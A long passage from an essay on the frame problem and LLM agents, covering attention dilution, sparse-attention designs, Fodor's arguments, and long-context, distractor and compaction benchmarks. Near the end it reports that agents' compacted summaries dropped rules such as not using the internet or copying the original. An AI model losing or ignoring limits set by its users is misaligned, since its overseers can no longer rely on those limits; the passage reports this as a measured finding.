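By the third day, the agent's context window may contain a hundred thousand tokens or more, and nearly all of them may be distractors, meaning text that does not bear on the current step. Suppose one attention head scores a single relevant item 5 points higher than each of N distractors, which all have the same score. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the distractors' scores to 0. The relevant item's share of the attention is then e^5/(e^5 + N), where e^5 is about 148.

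| Distractors (N) | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 |

The relevant item's score hasn't changed, but its share has almost disappeared. To keep half the total, it needs a lead L such that e^L = N, so L is the natural logarithm of N. Ten times as many distractors increase the required lead by only about 2.3 points.

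The example is much simpler than a real model. Real distractors have different scores, and a few that closely resemble the relevant item may do more harm than thousands that don't. A small share of attention can still have an effect, for example if the distractors' values largely cancel out. A model also has many heads in many layers, some of which may have learned to give relevant items a lead far larger than 5.

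Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in two small Google models processing about 4,000 tokens of computer code. This difference is the largest lead any item could have. It averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so a typical head could not have given half its attention to one item among more than a few hundred others. But the largest difference in any head was 14.8 in the first model and 32.7 in the second. A lead of 14.8 is enough to give one item half the attention among a million others, and a lead of 32.7 would be enough among more than 100 trillion.

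They also proved that every head eventually loses its focus as the text gets longer. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary has a limit, δ, on how far apart its scores can be, however long the text is. No item among n can therefore have a share of the head's attention greater than e^δ/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't imply that this happens at any length people use. A head that could reach a difference of 32.7 would lose its focus only on texts far longer than anyone has written.

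In practice, though, models' attention often spreads out much sooner when a text is longer than those they trained on. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. With 16 items, it gave nearly all its attention to the right one, but as they added more, its attention spread across the others. One of Mohsenvand's networks, also trained on at most 16 items, was right only 42% of the time with 4,096. When he made the same network use only the highest-scoring items instead of averaging over all of them, it was right at least 99.96% of the time. It had learned to compare the items correctly, and averaging caused the errors. Veličković and colleagues warn that ignoring the other items can make the answer worse in an ordinary transformer, where the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

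### How models handle a million tokens

In the original design, every head in every layer compares each token with every token before it. For a million tokens, that makes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons per head, as many as there are pairs in a million beliefs. Vaswani and colleagues already noted that the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, and they suggested limiting attention to nearby words.

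DeepSeek has published how its V4 models, which accept a million tokens, reduce this cost. Both models combine three methods:

- **Selection.** The model merges every few tokens into one compressed entry. A small scoring component, the indexer, compares the current token with all the earlier entries, and the attention heads use only those with the highest scores.
- **Heavy compression.** In other layers, the model merges many more tokens into each entry, and the heads use all of the entries.
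- **A window of recent text.** In both kinds of layer, the heads also use the most recent tokens uncompressed, because recent text is usually more relevant.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the indexer in the smaller model, V4-Flash, selects 512 entries in 21 layers. In 20 other layers, each entry stands for 128 tokens, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. According to DeepSeek, with a window of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for keys and values that its predecessor needed.

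The selection step is a rough comparison followed by a detailed one, as in the analogy program MAC/FAC. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's indexer learns to imitate the shares that the full attention mechanism would assign, but uses fewer heads and shorter vectors. It still has to score every earlier token or entry, so its total computation also grows with the square of the text's length. In a long enough text, the indexer can require more computation than the attention calculation it was meant to reduce.

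These models find what is relevant by examining everything in the window, at least roughly, at every step, and engineers have reduced the computation enough to make this practical. This supports the point Shanahan and Baars made against Carruthers, that checking a large number of items one at a time isn't a combinatorial explosion. But it solves the relevance problem only through speed, without organising the material so that there is less to check. The methods that reduce the computation can also lose information. If the indexer leaves out the sentence about the letters, that sentence has no direct effect in that layer, and a heavily compressed entry may not preserve it.

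The model uses its general knowledge differently. It multiplies its vectors by the weights, so the knowledge stored in those weights affects the result without the model having to go through a list of facts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. In most layers, a learned scoring rule chooses which groups of weights to use. Choosing takes no longer for an unusual question than for an ordinary one, though the choice may be worse.

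### Fodor's conditions

Within the context window, a transformer's processing is close to isotropic. A sentence about the post can affect a decision about computers, and vice versa, because nothing separates the two subjects. The model is also not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because the window has no fixed subject matter and may contain anything a person or the agent puts there.

In the language models that agents use, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computed the keys for the sentence about the letters on the first day, when the agent was reading the clinic's documents, and nothing later can change them. A key is like an index entry written before anyone knew what readers would look for. For the model to use that sentence on the third day, the plan to switch off the system has to produce a query that matches one of those keys. Training can make such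 matches likely, because it adjusts queries and keys together over a huge variety of texts, but it can't prepare for every use of a fact.

It is harder to say whether a transformer is Quinean. The softmax makes each item's share of attention depend on the scores of all the other items in the window, and the computer calculates that share in simple steps that each involve only a few numbers. So a computer can easily calculate at least one property that depends on everything in the window. But an item's share is different from the simplicity of a theory or the coherence of a body of beliefs. A network might learn to estimate those as well, but the theorems about coherence apply to it too.

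Fodor's argument about the plan to sail to Chicago doesn't apply directly to transformers, because he assumed that a thought keeps the same syntax in every context. In a transformer, the vectors for "there will be no wind tomorrow" differ depending on whether the preceding text is about sailing or driving.

A transformer is a counterexample to the claim that no computation can be sensitive to context in this way, but not to Fodor's claim that classical computation over sentence-like symbols can't be. Transformers do run on ordinary computers, which manipulate symbols according to their form, but Fodor's claim was about the symbols that express thoughts. The ones and zeros in a computer's memory don't stand for beliefs about wind, and the vectors that might do so are not sentences. The toy program with two lists of requirements is still the better counterexample to Fodor's claim.

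An agent meets Fodor's conditions much less well outside the window, and its thinking is at best isotropic about what is in the window. If the agent learns that the old system prints letters, this information enters the window but doesn't change the weights. The same is true when a document contradicts something in the weights, for example because the clinic's software has changed since the model was trained. The new information can outweigh the old while it is in the window, but the model may go back to the outdated fact once it has gone. Notes in external memory don't help unless the agent has some reason to fetch them. Fodor thought that people, by contrast, also revise beliefs they don't currently have in mind.

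### Can the same thought occur twice?

Fodor knew that neural networks could make representations depend on context, but he did not think this helped. He objected in 2000 that the same thought has to be able to occur in different contexts. A traveller who decides to drive instead of sail still believes that there will be no wind, though this belief mattered only to the plan to sail. In many networks of the time, a unit stood for a particular idea because of its connections to other units. Fodor argued that if the connections were different, nothing would make it the same idea, so such a network couldn't represent the same belief as important to one plan and unimportant to another.

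This objection fits ECHO, in which each unit stands for one proposition in one network, better than it fits transformers. In a transformer, a word begins with the same vector wherever it occurs, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, so much of the original information may survive. The tables that produce queries, keys and values are also the same at every position. An agent can also write "there will be no wind tomorrow" in its notes and reread the sentence while working on a different plan. The sentence has the same spelling both times, as Fodor required of a mental symbol, although the model produces different vectors from it.

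An older argument concerns how thoughts are built up. As Millière and Buckner recount, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed in 1988 that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A classical system explains this easily, because both sentences contain the same three symbols in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain this regularity or explain it only by implementing a classical system, in which case the classical theory is the real explanation.

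One reply, which Aydede associates with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, is that a network's representations can have structure without literally containing their parts. The classical symbol "G and F" contains the symbol G, but a vector might combine the information in "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" without containing a separate piece for each. Processes in the network could still respond to who loves whom. Supporters of this reply consider such a system radically different from a classical one.

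Experiments with transformers partly support both sides. Researchers train a model on artificial sentences that leave out certain combinations and then test it on those combinations. Millière and Buckner report nearly perfect results when the new sentences put familiar words into familiar grammatical patterns. With new patterns, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training, standard transformers at first failed almost completely. Later researchers found that the models had picked up misleading regularities in the training sentences, and results improved considerably without those regularities. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages and found that it could work out the rules of a new one about as accurately as people and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations.

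Researchers have also looked inside models. In one study, a transformer learned to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a is b" and "b is 7", whatever the variables and values were. Other studies of language models found vectors that act like labels, linking an object with its properties. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this implements a classical system.

The second half of the dilemma would be awkward for Fodor if it applied to agents. If a language model implements a classical system, and that system reliably finds relevant facts, then classical computation can do what Fodor doubted it could. He could avoid this result only by arguing that the classical part draws conclusions from facts that something else finds. That reasonably describes a system in which attention scores select information and other learned mechanisms apply rules to it, but then the non-classical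 part wouldn't be "merely" an implementation.

### Is learned relevance a solution?

Chow complained that earlier AI programs found useful information partly because programmers had worked out in advance what would be relevant. Nobody does this for a language model, but the millions of writers whose text it learns from have done something similar. People who write about replacing office computers mention printing, post and people without email, because those things have caused trouble. A model that learns to predict such texts will tend to connect these subjects. The writers recorded their judgements of relevance by putting one thing after another in ordinary prose, much as people in Clark's search engine example recorded theirs as links between pages.

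A model's ability can be real even if it learned these connections from text. Most people also learned from others that old office systems often do several jobs. But learning from text doesn't explain how anyone first discovers a connection that no text contains, and it may not explain how people manage with much less to learn from. Millière and Buckner note that language models encounter vastly more words than any child does.

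Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that language models reproduce patterns from texts in which people explained things, and so only appear to perform abduction. In one of their examples, someone finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee, and a model answers that he slipped or fainted, with slipping more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model favours slipping because slipping on a spill is a familiar story, and that it would be wrong if Bob had fainted because of diabetes. But a human investigator with only these facts might well guess the same, and a wrong guess can still be an inference to the best available explanation.

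They anticipate the objection that models sometimes do better than people, and answer that the models may have learned from many similar problems and would fail on one with an unfamiliar twist. This plausibly explained good exam results, but it is a much less plausible explanation of how an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, since no existing text contained a refutation. That result was a proof, not an explanation of evidence, so it doesn't settle whether models perform abduction. It does show that models can combine ideas in useful ways that people haven't already written down.

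Millière and Buckner identify a more general mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A training goal doesn't determine what mechanisms a model develops to meet it. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine attention or memory, the mechanisms one would have to examine to find out how a model selects relevant information. They are more convincing when they say that a model on its own proposes explanations without checking them. An agent, though, can check some of them, for example by looking at the printer's records before it switches off the old system.

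Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that language models also lack a pressure to abandon basic rules. They hold that a thinker abandons such a rule only when keeping it causes serious enough problems. In 1900, for example, the physicist Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, because the accepted theory implied that a hot object would give off infinite energy. Balani and Panda argue that errors create no such pressure in a model with fixed weights. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems became harder, while its predictions remained about as confident.

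Those results are a good reason not to trust a model's confidence, but they don't show that abduction requires a risk of physical harm. The infinite energy was a consequence of a theory on paper and did not hurt Planck. An agent can also meet a contradiction in writing. If its new program fails a test, the failure appears in the context window and can change what the agent does next. The agent may ignore the failure, as scientists have ignored contradictions.

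Lisa Miracchi raised a deeper objection in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020). She argued that intelligent agents respond to what things mean, whereas computation responds only to the form of its inputs. Her example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you don't arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in conversation and be worded in countless ways, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same wording may not be an invitation if the colleague is a close friend asking for advice on how to invite somebody else. Since no physical feature is common to all invitations or all gifts, she saw no hope of capturing the rule in a formal procedure that maps inputs to outputs. She predicted that systems which depend on form alone would work only in narrow or carefully controlled conditions.

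Language models have greatly weakened this prediction. Although they process only numbers, they can recognise invitations in wordings that nobody listed, and can usually tell them from requests for advice. The learned tables can do this without a physical feature that all invitations share, because they can combine a huge number of partial clues. However, Miracchi could accept this and still deny that the model responds to meaning. She thinks a thought's meaning depends on how the thinker is related to the world, and she expected progress to come from robots that act in it.

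Some philosophers think text can provide enough connection. Millière and Buckner describe the view that a model's words refer to things because the model learned them from people whose words referred to those things, much as a student can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Others think the meaning of a word is its role in inferences, which a model could learn from text alone. If either view is right, a model might respond to meaning by responding to form. But even if both are wrong, the agent may still remember the letters in time. Miracchi's objection is about whether the agent understands why the letters matter, and only indirectly about whether it finds them.

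Millière and Buckner argue that the answer depends a good deal on what one means by reasoning. Some philosophers require a reasoner to recognise that the premises support the conclusion, and it is doubtful that language models do this. Others require only that general procedures operate on structured representations, and there is growing evidence that transformers can meet that standard. Millière and Buckner recommend testing what happens inside a model. For example, to show that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers check that they can read this information from its vectors, then alter it and see whether the model chooses a different verb form. Researchers could test in a similar way whether the sentence about the letters made the clinic's agent keep the old system running.

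People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and in 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models have the same tendency. Another group found that models can develop a general mechanism for judging such arguments by their form, but that knowledge from other parts of the model can override it. Fodor contrasted thinking, which can draw on anything a person knows, with perception, which is largely encapsulated, or closed off from that knowledge. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. A logic module encapsulated in the same way would not be influenced by whether a conclusion was believable. The models have access to their wider knowledge, and they make the mistake because they fail to ignore it when only an argument's form should matter.

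## How well do language models tell relevant from irrelevant information?

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test language models on the frame problem itself. Each model had to act as a city guide and was given ten facts, including that an old café stood on the street, children were playing in the square, mimosa was in bloom in the park, the windows of a distant building had started to flash, the trains were late, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to sort the facts into those that affected the route and those it could ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt went on to say that the path near the café had closed and that the visitor would like to take a train to a museum afterwards. This request made the late trains relevant, although they had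 no bearing on the walk to the library.

Twelve models, one of them in two versions, took the test five times each. They could score up to 60 points for qualities such as picking out relevant information, adapting to changes and explaining the decision clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and several scored close to zero.

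The test leaves out the step that Fodor considered hard. A person who sets off for the library has to find the few useful facts among everything they know, whereas these models received a list of ten and could examine each one. The answers also couldn't be checked against a correct route, because the prompt doesn't give the locations of the library, the café or the unsafe building. GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own, and the only fault it identified in its own was inconsistency about the flashing windows. The right answer there is unclear, since the flashes could come from a fire alarm or a party. A compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored nine points lower than the original, and Oka suspected that small differences in wording might have affected the scoring. The high scores are still evidence that the leading models of early 2025 could sort a short list of familiar facts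 sensibly.

An overall score also doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. On the third day, the clinic's agent might miss the sentence about the letters, even though it is in the context window. It might find the sentence, mention it in its reasoning and switch off the old system anyway. Or it might postpone the switch-off because of an irrelevant note in the documents that the car park will be closed that week. Researchers have mostly studied these kinds of mistakes with separate tests.

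### Finding a fact in a long text

The best models now rarely miss a fact if the question describes it clearly. In one common test, a model reads a long conversation containing several similar pieces of writing and must reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). In a version with eight similar items and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. Six months before, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) had listed 36.6% for GPT-5.4 over the same range of lengths. At a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%.

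Older models had trouble with much shorter texts. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions and gave it 20 short documents with each one, one of which contained the answer. The model was right about 76% of the time when that document came first and 63% when it came last, but 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents at all it was right 56% of the time, so the documents didn't help when the answer was in the middle.

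In most tests of this kind, the question shares words with the passage that answers it. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes that overlap. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must say which character has been to Dresden. To answer, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens, and the accuracy of most of the other models fell by more than half. The clinic's agent has to make the same sort of connection, because a plan to switch off a computer system shares hardly any words with a remark about the post.

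Sometimes a fact matters only because of another fact, as the letters do only because the old system prints them. Tran and Saparov (2026) tested much longer chains of this kind in *GraphNIAH*. They gave eight recent models the reference lists of real scientific papers, mixed with unrelated text to make about 200,000 tokens. In one type of question, the model had to work out whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Many chains start from each paper and most don't reach the target, so the model has to search.

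Across all question types, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83 to 87% of questions correctly when the chain had up to 16 papers, and 59% when it had 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with eight papers to 54% with 32. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and three versions of Qwen 3.5 were already below 50% with eight. These four never answered correctly when asked how many papers could be reached from a given starting point.

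The unrelated text seems to have done little harm. Tran and Saparov tried computer code, essays, books, encyclopedia articles and the reference lists of other groups of papers, and found no reliable difference between them. When they lengthened the text from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but each setting had at most 100 questions, so the drop could have been chance.

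The models more likely stopped searching too soon. With chains of 16 papers or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. On multiple-choice questions, which always included a correct option, Luna scored 68% and the smallest Qwen model 72%. Tran and Saparov then added an option stating that none of the papers could be reached, which was never correct. Luna's score fell to 14% and the smallest Qwen model's to 15%. Both chose the new option about 85% of the time, after roughly half as much reasoning as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. An agent that is about to switch something off is in a similar position to Luna, because it can always answer that nothing else depends on it.

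In other tasks, whether a fact matters depends on everything that came before it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the game in which someone hides balls under cups and swaps the cups. If the question is about one ball, a swap matters only if that ball is under one of the two cups being swapped, which depends on the earlier swaps. With 512,000 tokens of input, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at finding facts, but on the cups task and two similar ones they often did no better than a simple strategy such as guessing.

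Yen and colleagues had told the models not to use code. An agent would normally be free to write a ten-line program that tracks the cups without mistakes, but such a program is less useful when people describe the changes in emails and meeting notes. Without code, many of the open models worked through the swaps one by one and reached their output limit before answering. Raising the limit improved scores, but only up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

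*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found much the same with somewhat older models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed when the tasks became harder. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will find what it needs, and the number of steps between the question and the relevant fact matters more.

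### Ignoring facts that do not matter

Tran and Saparov's models could disregard hundreds of pages of computer code, but an irrelevant fact does more harm when it seems to belong to the problem. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) recounts that researchers first noticed this with school mathematics problems. In one problem that Freda Shi and colleagues used in 2023, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. They added a sentence comparing Jessica's age with Claire's father's twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer. The models of the time solved far fewer problems with additions like this.

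Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information improved the results. The instruction didn't identify the irrelevant sentence, so the models must have been able to pick it out to some extent, but they did not always do so unprompted.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used a subtler distraction in a test called GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy on problems of this kind fell by as much as 65%.

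Using irrelevant numbers to solve a math problem is an understandable mistake. According to Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, hearers expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant, and in school problems nearly every number is. A model that has learned from many such problems will tend to use all the numbers. The same habit would mislead an agent working with a clinic's files, because nobody chose their contents to suit the agent's task.

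Models that reason at length before they answer are more resistant to distractors, but they still lose accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) tested small models on mathematics problems in Bengali. On one set of problems, distractors reduced the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 53.7% to 13.0%. Numbers that belonged to another person or thing in the story reduced accuracy the most. Reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as the other models.

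*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured where a small Qwen model directed its attention while it answered arithmetic questions with misleading information added. The model gave far more attention to these distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. One would expect this if a distractor's key matched the query almost as well as the relevant item's key did, because the distractor would then receive much of the available attention. The measurement doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, since a model may also attend to a distractor to rule it out.

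Coincidences can mislead a model too. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, the model was given a long series of examples and had to predict a market movement from a list of numbers. In the first two examples that GPT-OSS-120B checked, the answer matched the last number in the list. The model took this to be the rule, ignored the other examples and gave the wrong answer.

A fact can also be true and useful, but in a different situation. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a Pokémon game from 1996. The player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The agent spent many hours looking for tea it did not need. Breunig uses the case to illustrate how a mistaken idea, once it is in the context, can keep affecting later steps. The idea that the guard wanted tea presumably came from the model's weights,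 since texts about the two versions are easy to mix up.

### Using knowledge that is not in the text

Fodor was mainly interested in background beliefs, which a person may not think of for years until they become relevant. The nearest equivalent in a language model is knowledge held only in the weights. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can use such knowledge to explain something new. They used three fictitious chatbots, the first two borrowed from earlier research:

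- Pangolin always replies in German.
- Albatross replies only "yes" or "no", and is always wrong.
- Axolotl replies in words that begin with vowels.

They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of these chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. They then gave each model a conversation in which the replies attributed to it matched one of the three chatbots, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves. Because the descriptions were not in the context window, the model had to connect the replies with a description stored in its weights to give the right name.

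GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. It did so 49% of the time with no replies to go on, which suggests a bias towards that name, but the German replies clearly raised the rate. GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words that begin with vowels even made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

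Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A version that had earlier learned the description of Axolotl used such words half the time after four stages, while a version without that description took seven. The description apparently made the behaviour easier to learn, although nothing in the later training referred to it.

Deduction from facts in the weights is easier to arrange, because the question usually contains a word that also appears in the fact. Someone who asks what language Pangolin speaks, for example, has already named the chatbot. A few replies in German contain no such word, so GPT-4o's success with Pangolin is a modest example of what Fodor called isotropy. But it was the only success in six attempts, the models are now well out of date, and the relevant facts came from recent training on just three chatbots.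 Imran and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the training had placed German and the name Pangolin close together in the model's internal representations, so that one brought up the other without an inference in between. Much of human memory may work that way too. But they point out that association alone would not let a model answer questions such as which chatbot could not have written the replies.

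Models do very well with background knowledge that is more familiar. Yano and Sasano (2026), in *FrameBench*, tested whether models can distinguish the background situations that the same verb suggests in different sentences. "Running a shop", for instance, suggests staff and customers, and "running a race" does not. Several large models scored higher than the human reference group. (The test takes its name from frame semantics, a theory in linguistics that has nothing to do with the frame problem.)

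Language models can more easily supply background knowledge when a question calls for it than apply it when the question draws attention to something else. A question about a car wash became a popular example early in 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots tested in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. People discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem. The answer depends on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, which is so obvious that nobody would think to include it in the question.

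*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models assigned to "walk" and "drive" when they had to answer immediately. Six favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Across this and two similar situations, those six were right on only 9 of 108 prompts, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive". The need to bring the car made walking less probable, but the models weighed it against the short distance, when it should have settled the question at any distance. The models had no chance to reason first, so the experiment is better evidence about their immediate tendencies than about what an agent would do after some thought.

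Models often fail to use relevant knowledge that they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with similar traps, and the models did worse on questions that contained more irrelevant numbers. Some answers identified the trap but were still wrong. The paper also followed up on a group of these failures by asking about the commonsense fact on its own, which the models could often supply. *BrainBench* (2026) reached a similar diagnosis with 100 questions that people find trivially easy, on which the best of eight leading models scored 80.3%. It attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work, such as walking when a place is near.

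The text around a question can determine whether a model applies what it has learned. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when it received the car-wash question with a short set of instructions on how to reason about it. The researchers then placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products. The model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with the first prompt and in 6 of 20 with the second. Seven replies under the second prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving.

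## What should an agent keep when it cannot know what will matter?

An agent that works for days produces more text than its context window holds, so it has to drop or store some of that text before anyone knows what later steps will need. The clinic's agent had to decide what to do with the sentence about the reminder letters two days before it mattered.

A short summary can't preserve the answer to every possible later question. Suppose a history contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and a later step may depend on any one of them. There are 2^1000 possible histories, but a summary of fewer than 1,000 bits has fewer possible forms, so at least two histories must produce the same summary. Those two histories differ on some fact, and an agent with only the summary will get that fact wrong in one of them. If the agent had known which fact it would need, one bit would have been enough.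 *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models compaction this way, as a game in which an agent must answer a query from a message of limited length. It draws on communication complexity, the study of how much information parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

Real histories contain a lot of repetition and detail nobody will need, so summaries can do much better than this worst case. How much better depends on how well the agent guesses what later steps will need.

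### The cost of keeping everything

In 2024 many developers hoped to avoid choosing what to keep by putting everything in the context window. Breunig recalls that windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million, and that one model, Llama 4 Scout, accepted ten million but never caught on.

Even if the history fits, rereading it is expensive. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends at a million tokens. If the model processes the whole history at every step, it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on:

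2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 125,250 = 250.5 million tokens

Twice as many steps would cost about four times as much.

Caching makes most of this rereading cheaper. When two texts begin the same way, the model computes the same keys and values for the shared part, so the company running it can store them and charge less for those tokens. If a stored token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the 500 steps cost about as much as 26 million new tokens. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found substantial savings with all four.

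Shortening the history can still save money. In the coding tasks that *CliffCompaction* (2026) measured, stored tokens made up 78% of the bill when the agent kept everything. Compaction saved 34 cents per task on those tokens and added 6 cents in other costs, so the total fell by half.

However, the cache works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. If an agent removes a paragraph near the start, the model has to process everything after it again. In an example from *CADOC* (2026), immediately replacing old material cut the tokens the model read over the task by 56% but raised the cost of reading by 3.67%. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that compaction has an advantage over continual removal because it leaves the beginning unchanged until the next compaction. So it is often cheaper to remove a lot at once than a little at every step.

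The cheapest method may not be the most reliable. In a small test in *Parsing the Stream* (2026), caching reduced the cost of keeping the full history from $2.03 to about $0.37, less than the $0.66 for a selected and regularly updated context. But the agent succeeded about 74% of the time with the full history and every time with the selected one.

Developers use several methods to shorten what the model reads. They differ in when the judgement about relevance takes place.

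| Method | What happens to older text | When and how the choice is made |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Software replaces old tool results with a placeholder | Before the task, by a fixed rule about age |
| Compaction | A model replaces the history with a summary | When the window fills up, from the state of the work at that point |
| Editable notes | The agent writes selected facts in a file | As the agent works, whenever it decides to write something down |
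| Similarity search | Software stores notes and fetches those that resemble the current request | At the later step, by a measure of resemblance |
| Keyword search | Software keeps a full log, which the agent can search | At the later step, when the agent chooses its search words |
| Subtasks | Another agent starts with an empty window | When the first agent writes the instructions, and again when the second writes its report |

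### Masking and compaction

Masking replaces old results with a placeholder, on the assumption that they matter less than new ones. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 500 real software problems. In their preliminary experiments, results such as file contents and test logs made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. They masked results more than about ten turns old but kept the agent's own reasoning and actions.

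With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the best model tested, the agent solved 54.8% of the problems using masking, at 61 cents each. It solved 53.8% with summaries at 64 cents each, and 53.4% with the full history at $1.29 each. Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode did worse with a shortened history. It solved 40.4% of the problems with the full history, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

A coding agent can usually open a file again, which helps explain why such a crude rule works. The clinic's agent could also reopen the document about the letters, but something would have to prompt it to do so. Ten turns after the agent read the document, the sentence would be gone from the context window unless the agent had repeated it in its own reasoning.

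Compaction at least lets a model consider each item's content. Even so, according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), users of coding agents complain that after compaction, the agents revive rejected approaches, redo finished work and act on plans that haven't been approved yet.

These complaints are hard to detect in test scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, with compaction triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers when compaction was frequent. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold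 and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

Salle and colleagues think compaction does little harm on these tests because the goal never changes and the agent's work is in files it can reread. If compaction drops an instruction that appeared only in the conversation, the agent can't recover it from those files.

### How instructions get lost

The agents that rebuilt programs were given three rules, stated once in the first message: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the agents were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Each summary started from the previous one, so a lost rule did not come back. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73.

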